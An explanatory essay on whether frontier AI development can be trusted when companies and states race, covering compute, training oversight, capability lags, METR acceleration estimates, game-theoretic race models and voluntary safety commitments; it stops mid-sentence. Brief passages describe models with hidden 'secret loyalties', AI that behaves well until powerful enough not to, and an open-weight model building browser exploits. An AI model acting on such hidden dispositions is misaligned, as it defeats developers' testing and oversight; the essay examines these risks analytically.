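# Can AI development be trusted to benefit everyone when companies and states are racing?

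## What would it mean to trust the way AI is developed?

A small number of organisations, most of them American or Chinese companies, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Governments fund these companies, buy from them and sometimes build systems of their own. A *frontier developer* is any company or state body that builds AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Frontier developers compete hard for customers, investors and researchers, and the states behind them compete for military and economic advantage. Almost all frontier developers also say they are building AI for everyone's benefit.

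Those two facts are compatible, since competition has served the public well in plenty of industries. But a competitor has reasons to cut corners and to sound reassuring while doing it, which makes its assurances weak evidence. Most of the people who would be harmed by a mistake have no part in the decisions.

### Trust in a model and trust in a process

When people ask whether AI is trustworthy, they usually have a particular model in mind. Testers can learn a good deal about that model by running it thousands of times, trying to provoke bad behaviour and counting how often they succeed. But their findings go out of date. According to the AI researcher Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the American developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.1 in September, and by early December Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any public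 model. Even careful tests of the June model were by then two versions out of date.

Trusting the way AI is developed means trusting models that nobody has built yet, so tests of today's model can't show whether that trust is justified. That depends on what the developer does when a test gives a bad result and a rival is about to release a model, and on whether outsiders would find out.

Trusting a developer means trusting its competence as well as the intentions in its mission statement. A developer that means well can still fail, because the methods for keeping very capable AI under control are immature. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, conceded in September 2026 that it does not know how to get safely all the way to AI that improves itself.

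When people can judge neither a developer's intentions nor its competence, they rely on outside constraints such as laws, contracts and inspectors. Passengers board an aircraft without knowing the airline's character because licensing bodies check airlines and investigators examine accidents. Constraints can also outlast a change of chief executive, owner or government, which good intentions may not. But they cannot replace competence, because a law can require a safe system even if nobody knows how to build one.

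*Assurance* means grounds for confidence in a developer's claim that do not rest on the developer's word. For example, readers gain some assurance when an outside laboratory repeats a company's test and gets the same reassuring result. *Verification* is a narrower term for another party checking that a developer or state is keeping a rule or an agreement.

### What counts as broadly beneficial

AI is *broadly beneficial*, as the term is used here, if it stays under human control, nobody uses it to give a few people an advantage over everyone else, and its gains are widely shared. A development process can do well on one of these conditions and badly on another. Suppose a government project produces a system that always does exactly what its operators tell it, and the operators are a dozen officials who use it to watch their opponents and stay in office. The system is firmly under human control,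 but the rest of the population is worse off than before, and would be less so if the officials controlled the system less reliably.

When a company publishes its *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can run the model and alter it. This spreads the gains and makes a monopoly harder, but it also means that no one can recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous, and that anyone can use it to attack others. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled its model Kimi K3 and announced that it would publish the weights. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explained that this made commercial sense because demand had overwhelmed Moonshot's own computers within three days, and publication would let other organisations run the model on theirs. When the research group Epoch AI tested another Chinese open-weight model, GLM 5.3,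 the model used security patches that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*.

So "is it good for everyone?" needs three answers, and a developer can truthfully give the favourable one while leaving out the others.

### How developers make a frontier model

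Production starts with *compute*, meaning the chips and computing operations that train and run AI models. The chips sit in data centres that draw a great deal of power, so outsiders can see this stage better than any later one. They can count chip sales, track shipments and look at buildings, but they cannot tell from a building what its chips are doing. Bogaart and colleagues reported that, according to Epoch AI's data on chip imports, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has been in the United States and about 10% in China. They also reported that new capacity is doubling every nine months.

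Training comes next. In pretraining, a program adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the program strengthens whatever led to success. Developers shape a model's character and loyalties during training, and outsiders can see very little of this. An inspector would need the training data, the instructions, records of how compute was allocated, and conversations with the staff. Companies can grant this kind of access. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, interview relevant staff and see metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, and scores for unreleased models (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

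Developing an AI model produces a file of weights. Outsiders can ask who can copy that file and whether customers use the same model that testers examined.

Then the developer tests the model, often under a *frontier safety framework*, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it looks for and what it will do if it finds them. Outside testers can also run their own experiments if the developer gives them the real model early enough. Even thorough testing can miss a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition trained into the model to serve a particular person or group, because the model could behave perfectly until that person or group needed its help.

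The public sees a model at release, when the developer either sells access over the internet and keeps the weights, or publishes them. Anybody can then study how the model behaves. But developers use their models internally before releasing them, and their best models may be ones the public has never seen. This affects even simple measurements. According to Mowshowitz, an estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up rose from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times once METR could include recent internal models. A rule that takes effect only at release would not cover this earlier internal use.

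### Who is racing at the end of 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close together in the lead. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was closer to the top than any Google model had been since February. A few weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record. The three companies are ahead of Meta and Amazon, whose model Ergo is the best American model with published weights.

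The strongest Chinese developers include Moonshot, Z.ai (which makes the GLM models) and DeepSeek, and all three publish weights.

Governments pay for AI research and supercomputers, are large customers through their armed forces and ministries, and set the rules for trading chips across borders. Some also build their own models, which so far are well behind the leading ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released everything, including the data. A government with these roles is hardly a neutral regulator, because it wants the companies it regulates to win.

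Raschka measures how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models by finding the day a public closed model first reached the same score. By this measure, the lag on December 3, 2026 was 93 days for Moonshot's best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The lag is longer in some fields, including cybersecurity, where Epoch AI's Barry calculated that it was six to seven months in October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

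How far China appears to lag depends on the measure. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that when the model appeared in October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55 on its general index, above GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53 and below only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. On that index alone, China hardly seemed behind. But the gap may also be larger than it looks, because all these comparisons use public models, and Raschka adds that the closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A lag of three to seven months is a fair summary of what outsiders can measure, and it is short enough that every leader can plausibly believe it would lose the lead by pausing for half a year.

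### How fast the frontier is moving

METR usually measures the pace of AI progress by *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks a model completes on half its attempts. On METR's original chart, the horizon of the leading models doubled every four months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. They found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Mozilla puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, at about 12 hours.

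METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's earlier analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that size would put a 12-hour horizon anywhere between about 5 and 28 hours.

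Time horizons also depend on the type of task. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated horizons with what OpenAI and Google report from real work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. This is a serious objection to the idea that a model with a 12-hour horizon can do a colleague's long day of work. It is a weaker objection to the trend on tasks with checkable answers, which include much of the programming in AI research. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would double more than four times while a legislature took eighteen months to pass a law.

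### Why automated research makes a small lead matter more

*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Nobody has fully automated this process, but developers have automated parts of it. Kahn reports that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every human workday. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

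The most careful outside estimate of the effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. With models from all developers included, the acceleration was 1.4 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public has to rely largely on METR's judgment for the 80% figure.

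Doubling the overall pace takes much more than doubling the researchers' output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through why. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment. Capability grows through better algorithms and through more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must carry the whole increase, which means improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. (This is what the arithmetic gives if algorithms supplied between half and two thirds of the earlier growth.) Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

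research output ∝ √(labour × experiment compute),

so with compute fixed, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up. Cotra rounds the speed-up to 2 to 3 times and gets a 4- to 9-fold increase in labour. She then raises the figure to about 10 because the easy ideas go first. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. The agreement is encouraging but not worth much: self-reports of productivity are unreliable, and the square depends entirely on the assumption of equal importance.

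In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes how AI progress could feed on itself, with more capable models adding research labour, which increases total research effort and leads to still more capable models. Davidson argues that a twofold speed-up rules out the view that scarce compute would stop this loop immediately, but that compute could still hold it back later and that a runaway acceleration is "far from inevitable".

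Even without a runaway, faster research turns the same lead in time into a larger lead in capability. Suppose one developer repeats each of another's steps three months later. If research runs at twice the old pace, the leader is ahead by what used to be six months of progress, and at eight times the old pace, by two years. The leader might then have systems that break the follower's defences or do work the follower cannot. Followers can catch up in several ways, including *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. But a leader who expects its advantage to grow has more reason to protect it and less reason to spend any of those three months on safety work. Very few people would hold that advantage. Some researchers hope that automated research will also solve the control problem, and it may, but safety research would have to speed up as much as everything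 else, and the race itself does not make developers divide their machines' time that way.

### Three tests: incentive, visibility, consequence

Many mechanisms promise to make this process trustworthy, from company charters to treaties. Three tests help to judge them.

A mechanism passes the test of *incentive* if it changes what developers want to do. Developers' good intentions are not enough. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. If people this senior feel unable to act on their worries, a mechanism that relies on those worries will not do much.

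*Visibility* is how much outsiders can see of what developers do. METR saw a great deal inside Anthropic, and the public saw a fraction of that. An outsider who needs the developer's invitation to return is also less free to look around than one with a legal right to enter.

The test of *consequence* is whether anything happens when developers break their word, and who decides that they have. Anthropic's framework includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In a November 2026 filing with the securities regulator, the company said it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Based on the same policy and METR's findings, Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic wrote the threshold, holds most of the evidence and decides whether it has been met.

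## Does competition make developers less careful?

A company that judges its own compliance has more reason to be lenient when a rival is close behind. This raises the fear of a *race to the bottom*, in which each developer lowers its safety standards because it expects its rivals to do so. Researchers can't rerun the AI race without competitors to see how much difference competition makes, so they have turned to mathematical models. These can show what you would have to assume about the race to expect carelessness, and some of those assumptions can be checked. But the models can't measure how careful OpenAI or Google actually is.

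### A race to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

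A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival's AI works, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its *enmity*, the loss it feels when a rival succeeds. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams end up at a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

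The simplest case has two teams that know each other's capabilities. Call the leader's advantage Δ, and suppose the leader chooses safety level s. The second team can overtake only by dropping its own safety below s − Δ. It would then win an AI that works with probability of about s − Δ, so that is roughly its expected payoff. If it accepts second place instead, the leader's AI works with probability s and the second team expects s(1 − e). It therefore stays behind as long as

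s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to build the safest AI it can without letting the rival overtake it, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader chooses s = 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%. With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.5 or more is enough for complete safety.

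The problem is clearest when the teams are almost level. With enmity of 0.5 and a lead of only 0.01, the leader's safety level is 0.02 and disaster is 98% likely, so both teams' expected payoffs are close to zero. If the second team had let the leader take full precautions, the leader would have got 1 and the second team 0.5. But if the leader were fully careful, the second team could win by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.99, which would raise its expected payoff to about 0.99. The leader has to cut its precautions to prevent this, which gives the second team a reason to cut further.

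### More rivals and more information

With more teams, the leader is more likely to have a close rival. When the capabilities of all n teams are public and μ is no greater than e, the average chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)). If μ and e are both 1, this chance is 67% for two teams and 83% for five.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, more surprisingly, that information can be dangerous. They compared teams that know nobody's capability (including their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

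| Teams | μ | Enmity | Nobody's known | Own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A higher μ means that skill matters more compared with cutting corners, and it always lowers the risk. Ignorance is safest in every row. Which of the other two cases is worse depends on the setting. A team that knows only its own capability gambles when it is weak, so a reckless winner is likely only if every team is weak. When all capabilities are public, one close rival is enough to make a strong leader reckless. (For the same reason, extra teams can reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a weak team then rarely wins.)

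This finding complicates the case for letting outsiders see more of what developers do. If published test scores mainly show developers how close their rivals are, publication could make the race worse. But the finding depends on the 2013 model's assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees a win. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, let luck play a part, so that a small lead only improves a team's odds. Once luck matters enough, public knowledge of capabilities is usually safer than private knowledge, because teams that discover they are far apart stop competing so hard. The researchers also dropped the assumption that only the winner's AI can do damage. This made the race more dangerous, partly because each team could leave the safety work to the others.

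The 2013 teams also choose their safety levels only once, so they cannot respond to what a rival does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Danger begins when the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge. Secrecy increases the temptation to break an understanding to go slowly, because a firm that hides its internal progress until it deploys can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. This model seems closer to the situation in 2026, when developers release new models every few months and keep their best ones private for a while. The 2013 result is a better guide to a one-off race.

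### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People who think restraint is hopeless often describe the AI race as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In a *stag hunt*, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while each can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will, and a rabbit if the other won't.

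In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher shows that the same race can be either game, depending on how dangerous the technology is. In the model, two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If neither builds it, nothing changes. If only one does, that side either wins the race or loses control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for both. If both build it, each is equally likely to finish first, and the risk of catastrophe is the same as when only one builds.

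Suppose winning is worth 10, losing to the rival −10 and catastrophe −90. With a 5% chance of catastrophe, building alone is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5. The other outcomes follow in the same way, with the first number in each cell being our side's payoff:

| 5% chance of catastrophe | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| We pause | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| We build | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

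Building is better in both columns, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. With a 20% chance of catastrophe the table changes:

| 20% chance of catastrophe | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| We pause | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| We build | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

Now we prefer to pause if the rival pauses and to build if the rival builds, which makes the game a stag hunt. The game changes when the chance of catastrophe reaches W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss in a catastrophe. This threshold is 10% if catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, as in these tables, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

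Promises are more likely to work in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, a side that trusts its rival completely still gains by cheating, so an agreement needs penalties. In a stag hunt, neither side wants to cheat if it is sure the other won't, so the difficulty is being sure. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) observe in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that any change to the payoffs or to the players' trust that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but that the reverse isn't true.

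But cooperating in a stag hunt can still be hard. Askell and colleagues assume that a player cooperates when doing so has the higher expected payoff, given how likely the other player is to cooperate. By that rule, if the chance of catastrophe is 20%, as in the table, we should pause only if we think the rival is more than 44% likely to pause. At a 12% chance of catastrophe we would have to be 81% confident, and at 10%, certain. The philosophy teacher notes that Amodei and Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, have both put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more. So the race may well be a stag hunt for them, but perhaps only just.

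Hunter Ash, an opponent quoted in the post, argues that AI is unlike nuclear weapons because a country that pauses while its rival secretly builds a controllable superintelligence has lost and can't retaliate. The teacher correctly replies that how bad it is to lose doesn't change which game the countries are playing. But it does change how much trust the game requires. If losing were worth −30 instead of −10, the 44% in the previous paragraph would rise to 62%.

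Players also act on their own estimates of the risk. A developer that puts it at 2% may be in a prisoner's dilemma while a more worried rival is in a stag hunt, in which case the rival has good reason not to trust that developer. Not everyone is sure, either, that the harm of a catastrophe would so far outweigh the benefit of winning. One reader commented that for an individual leader, getting superintelligence quickly might mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age.

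### When danger doesn't slow the race

Fudenberg and Koh model firms that behave much as the payoff tables would suggest. Of the two strategies they compare, only racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is low. When the hazard is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader waits for safety knowledge to catch up. In between, the firms might race or wait, depending on what each expects the other to do. Faster safety research and a longer-term outlook on profits both make restraint easier to sustain.

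*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about danger. It describes a "suicide region" in which competitors race even though they expect a net loss, and a higher risk of catastrophe makes this region larger. The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about what happens to the follower. Here the follower is doomed, so even a slim chance of surviving as the winner is worth taking. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep earning profits while they wait, and a firm that falls behind can catch up. The suicide-region model is more convincing if you expect the first superintelligence to give its owner lasting control over everyone else. So far, though, followers have been a few months behind and stayed in business, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's model better.

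Firms may race at an expected loss even if coming second wouldn't ruin them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In the model, each firm expects to benefit from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, achieving AGI has negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a firm that drops out will still suffer in any catastrophe another firm causes, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

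The effect of extra money or computing power also depends on the critical size. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. Below the critical size, they also lower the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives, because firms with good prospects spend part of the increase on safety. Above it, they raise the risk. A government that restricts compute in an industry with two or three firms could therefore delay AGI but make it less safe when it arrives. Nobody knows the critical size for the real industry, which makes it hard to base policy on this result.

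Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to estimate how large the effect of competition might be. Each company chooses how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable. Slowing down gives safety research time to reduce the danger, and Gan asked how much danger an extra month would have to remove before a company would accept the delay. For N competing companies the answer is

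Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The first term is ordinary impatience, r (0.25% a month), multiplied by the number of companies, N, because each company counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds. The second term is the reward for beating rivals, which depends on how much arriving early improves the odds of winning (κ) and on the winner's share of the industry's value (π). With three companies, the terms come to 0.75% and 7.5%, so a company would take an extra month only if it cut the cumulative hazard by about 8.3 percentage points. If one rule bound all three companies, a cut of 0.25 points would be enough.

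In Gan's main scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to go from automating AI engineering to surpassing human experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. Without the rule, the chance is 53% with two companies and 81% with four. These figures are not forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. The common rule is extreme, since it leaves only 0.06% of compute for making models more capable. Gan also removed the two pressures one at a time. Without the reward for beating rivals, the chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 12%. When the companies still competed for that reward but counted all the danger their own research added, it fell to 33%. The companies race this fast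 only under both pressures, because a company that counts only a third of the danger it adds will accept three times as much danger for the same gain from speed.

The companies in Gan's model also partly offset safety requirements imposed on them. When every company had to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, they also shifted more compute into the race, and the chance of catastrophe fell only to 54%. A rule that requires more safety effort without limiting speed would achieve less than its supporters hope.

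The models differ on whether one company's caution would lead its rivals to be careful too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that if a firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its rivals should also slow down. In Gan's model, rivals might slow down or speed up, depending on the size of the prize.

### Warnings that rivals distrust

If a race becomes a stag hunt only when the players think it is dangerous enough, evidence of danger should help, but that evidence usually comes from a competitor. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 conference paper, considers two companies that each have a private way of detecting danger and must decide whether to start a costly safety project. In the model, each company sets its threshold for action too high because it fears losing its place in the race, so even a compelling warning fails to produce joint action. A company can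 also damage its credibility by disclosing only its most alarming evidence. Rivals believe a warning most readily when they can almost verify the evidence themselves.

A rival that believes the warning may also respond badly. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses the episode to introduce a theoretical model in which every warning is true and everyone knows it. A competitor learns from the warning that the danger is real, which is a reason to be careful, but also that the company giving it is probably ahead, which is a reason to hurry. Sometimes the second reason is stronger, and the competitor speeds up. Companies with the most valuable leads then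 stay silent more often, because they have the most to lose by speaking.

Ding's results do not support silence as a policy. If a company warns people only to reduce the risk of an accident that would hurt it too, its warnings lower that risk overall, even after its rival reacts. Warnings are no longer guaranteed to lower the risk if outsiders pay companies to report. Reporting confidentially to the people who need to fix the problem helps, since it gives the rival less to react to.

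### Ordinary reasons to be careful

Drug companies compete fiercely to be first, but they still test their drugs. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, ask why AI should be different. They answer that in older industries, customers leave careless companies, victims sue them, and regulators can fine them or keep their products off the market.

These pressures exist in AI too, but Askell and colleagues think they are weaker. Customers can't easily tell how safe a complicated model is, and waiting to see which models fail doesn't help if the first failure is a catastrophe. Many of the victims would not be customers. Courts can't make a company pay more than it owns, so the worst outcomes count for less in its planning than they should. Regulators struggle to understand the technology, and companies can move to another country. Some of this has changed since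 2019, when there was hardly any law specifically about AI, but the public would still lose more in a catastrophe than the company would.

The argument that competition causes a race to the bottom also assumes that being first is worth a lot. Askell and colleagues point out that companies that enter a market late often do better, because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. AI offers some support for this, since a lead of only three months, like the one over Moonshot, gives a company little reason to be reckless. But the leaders may expect automated research to make their next lead last longer, and their behaviour depends on what they expect.

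Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit because this gives a useful worst case, but they don't find the assumption plausible, and staff and investors often do care what a product does to people. They also warn that if everyone describes companies as pure profit-seekers, or rivals as enemies, the description can come true. In a stag hunt, a developer that would pause if it thought its rival was 50% likely to do the same will race after hearing often enough that the real figure is 20%. In a prisoner's dilemma, hearing this would make no difference, because racing was already the better choice.

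### The race to the top

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competition can also raise standards. In a *race to the top*, good safety practice wins a company staff, customers or standing, so rivals copy the practice. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says that after a few do, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

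Suppose careful companies attract better staff and so regain half the speed they lose to precautions. In the 2013 model, the second team then has to cut its safety twice as far to overtake, so the leader's safety level doubles from Δ/e to 2Δ/e. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the chance of disaster falls from 70% to 40%. If careful companies regained all the lost speed, there would be no reason to cut safety.

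It is unclear how far recruitment makes up for the disadvantage of being careful. Amodei's evidence is his recollection of conversations with people he had just hired. The effect he describes is plausible for practices that job candidates can see and other companies can copy quickly. It is harder to believe that recruitment could make up for holding back a company's best model for six months, because some excellent researchers would admire the decision but others would go wherever the best model was.

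Amodei also admits that a company has more influence on its rivals when it leads, but that taking the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is therefore running two races and encouraging others to join both. He considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks even Anthropic's "top" is far below what superintelligence requires. He also points out that a company could set a good example from second place, and Amodei concedes in a footnote that this works to some extent. Mowshowitz likes the recruitment mechanism but suspects that candidates may tell Anthropic what they think it wants to hear, which would mislead other companies about what attracts staff.

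Mowshowitz's objection about standards is the more damaging one. Companies that copy each other can all end up with the best practice any of them has tried, and that may still not be good enough. In the same essay, Amodei also calls for laws that would limit how fast AI advances, so he doesn't rely only on companies setting an example.

### What the models leave out

In the 2013 model, any team can make its AI completely safe by working slowly enough. Real developers don't know how to make a superintelligent system safe at any speed, as OpenAI has conceded. Gan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's model are more realistic on this point because in them safety knowledge takes time to build up, but they still assume that developers will eventually acquire it.

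The models also assume that safety work mostly puts a developer at a disadvantage. But competition encourages safety work that improves the product, since customers want an AI that follows instructions and doesn't delete their files. It gives developers less reason to guard against an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to do otherwise, because customers wouldn't notice whether those precautions had been taken.

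Most of the numbers the results depend on are also unknown. Outsiders can estimate the lead between two developers, at least for public models, but nobody has measured enmity or the trade-off between precautions and speed.

Nearly all the payoffs in these models go to the racers. In the 2013 model, an AI that works exactly as its makers intend is a complete success, even if they use it to dominate everyone else. Gan leaves out customers' gains and any harm to people outside the companies. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, since having fewer teams usually lowers the risk of disaster. A merger would also put one group in control of the result, and their model includes no harm to the rest of the world from that.

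## Have AI companies kept their voluntary promises?

If competition makes developers less careful, they are likely to keep the promises that barely affect their ability to compete, and to drop or reinterpret those that put them at a serious disadvantage. Frontier developers have made public safety promises since 2023, so there is now a record to check.

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour (*red-teaming*), protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and publish what their models can and can't do. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Companies signed a second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.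 Each company agreed to publish a frontier safety framework, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below the thresholds it had set. Neither set of promises included penalties for breaking them.

### Scoring the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They answered each question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 answers. The whole team settled the rest.

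The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks on the three questions.) Every company had described its models' capabilities, which it would want to advertise anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government.

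A zero in this study means the researchers found no published evidence. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish any, and a company that guards its model weights well has good reason not to explain how. So the low scores show that the public can't tell whether companies kept their word, not that companies broke it. Other scores are generous. Meta got a point for protecting children because it had partnered with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse.

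The study also doesn't show that signing changed how companies behaved. The first seven signatories scored 69% on average and the group that signed in September scored 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were already closer to the commitments.

One of the five points OpenAI missed was for a programme to detect insider threats. In October 2026 the company disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that former employees were not surprised, and cites five people who said staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Here, the lack of published evidence may have reflected a real weakness.

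### How a frontier safety framework works

Under a frontier safety framework, a developer chooses a *capability threshold*, a point at which a model could help cause very serious harm, and tests whether new models have reached it. The developer promises to put stronger safeguards in place if a model has reached the threshold, or if the developer can't rule that out.

Anthropic published its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. The mechanism has worked at least once. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer make a strong case that its newest models would be of little help to someone with modest resources trying to make a biological or chemical weapon, so it tightened security and added *classifiers*, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers.

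A harder example is the threshold for automated research in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A model crosses it if Anthropic determines that the model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified in the policy's version history that this means doubling the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve (Anthropic, 2026). By Cotra's arithmetic, doubling researchers' productivity would fall well short of that.

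No single test can show whether a model has crossed this threshold, so Anthropic weighs several kinds of evidence. In February it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

Anthropic then has two lists of safeguards. The first is what it plans to do whatever its rivals do:

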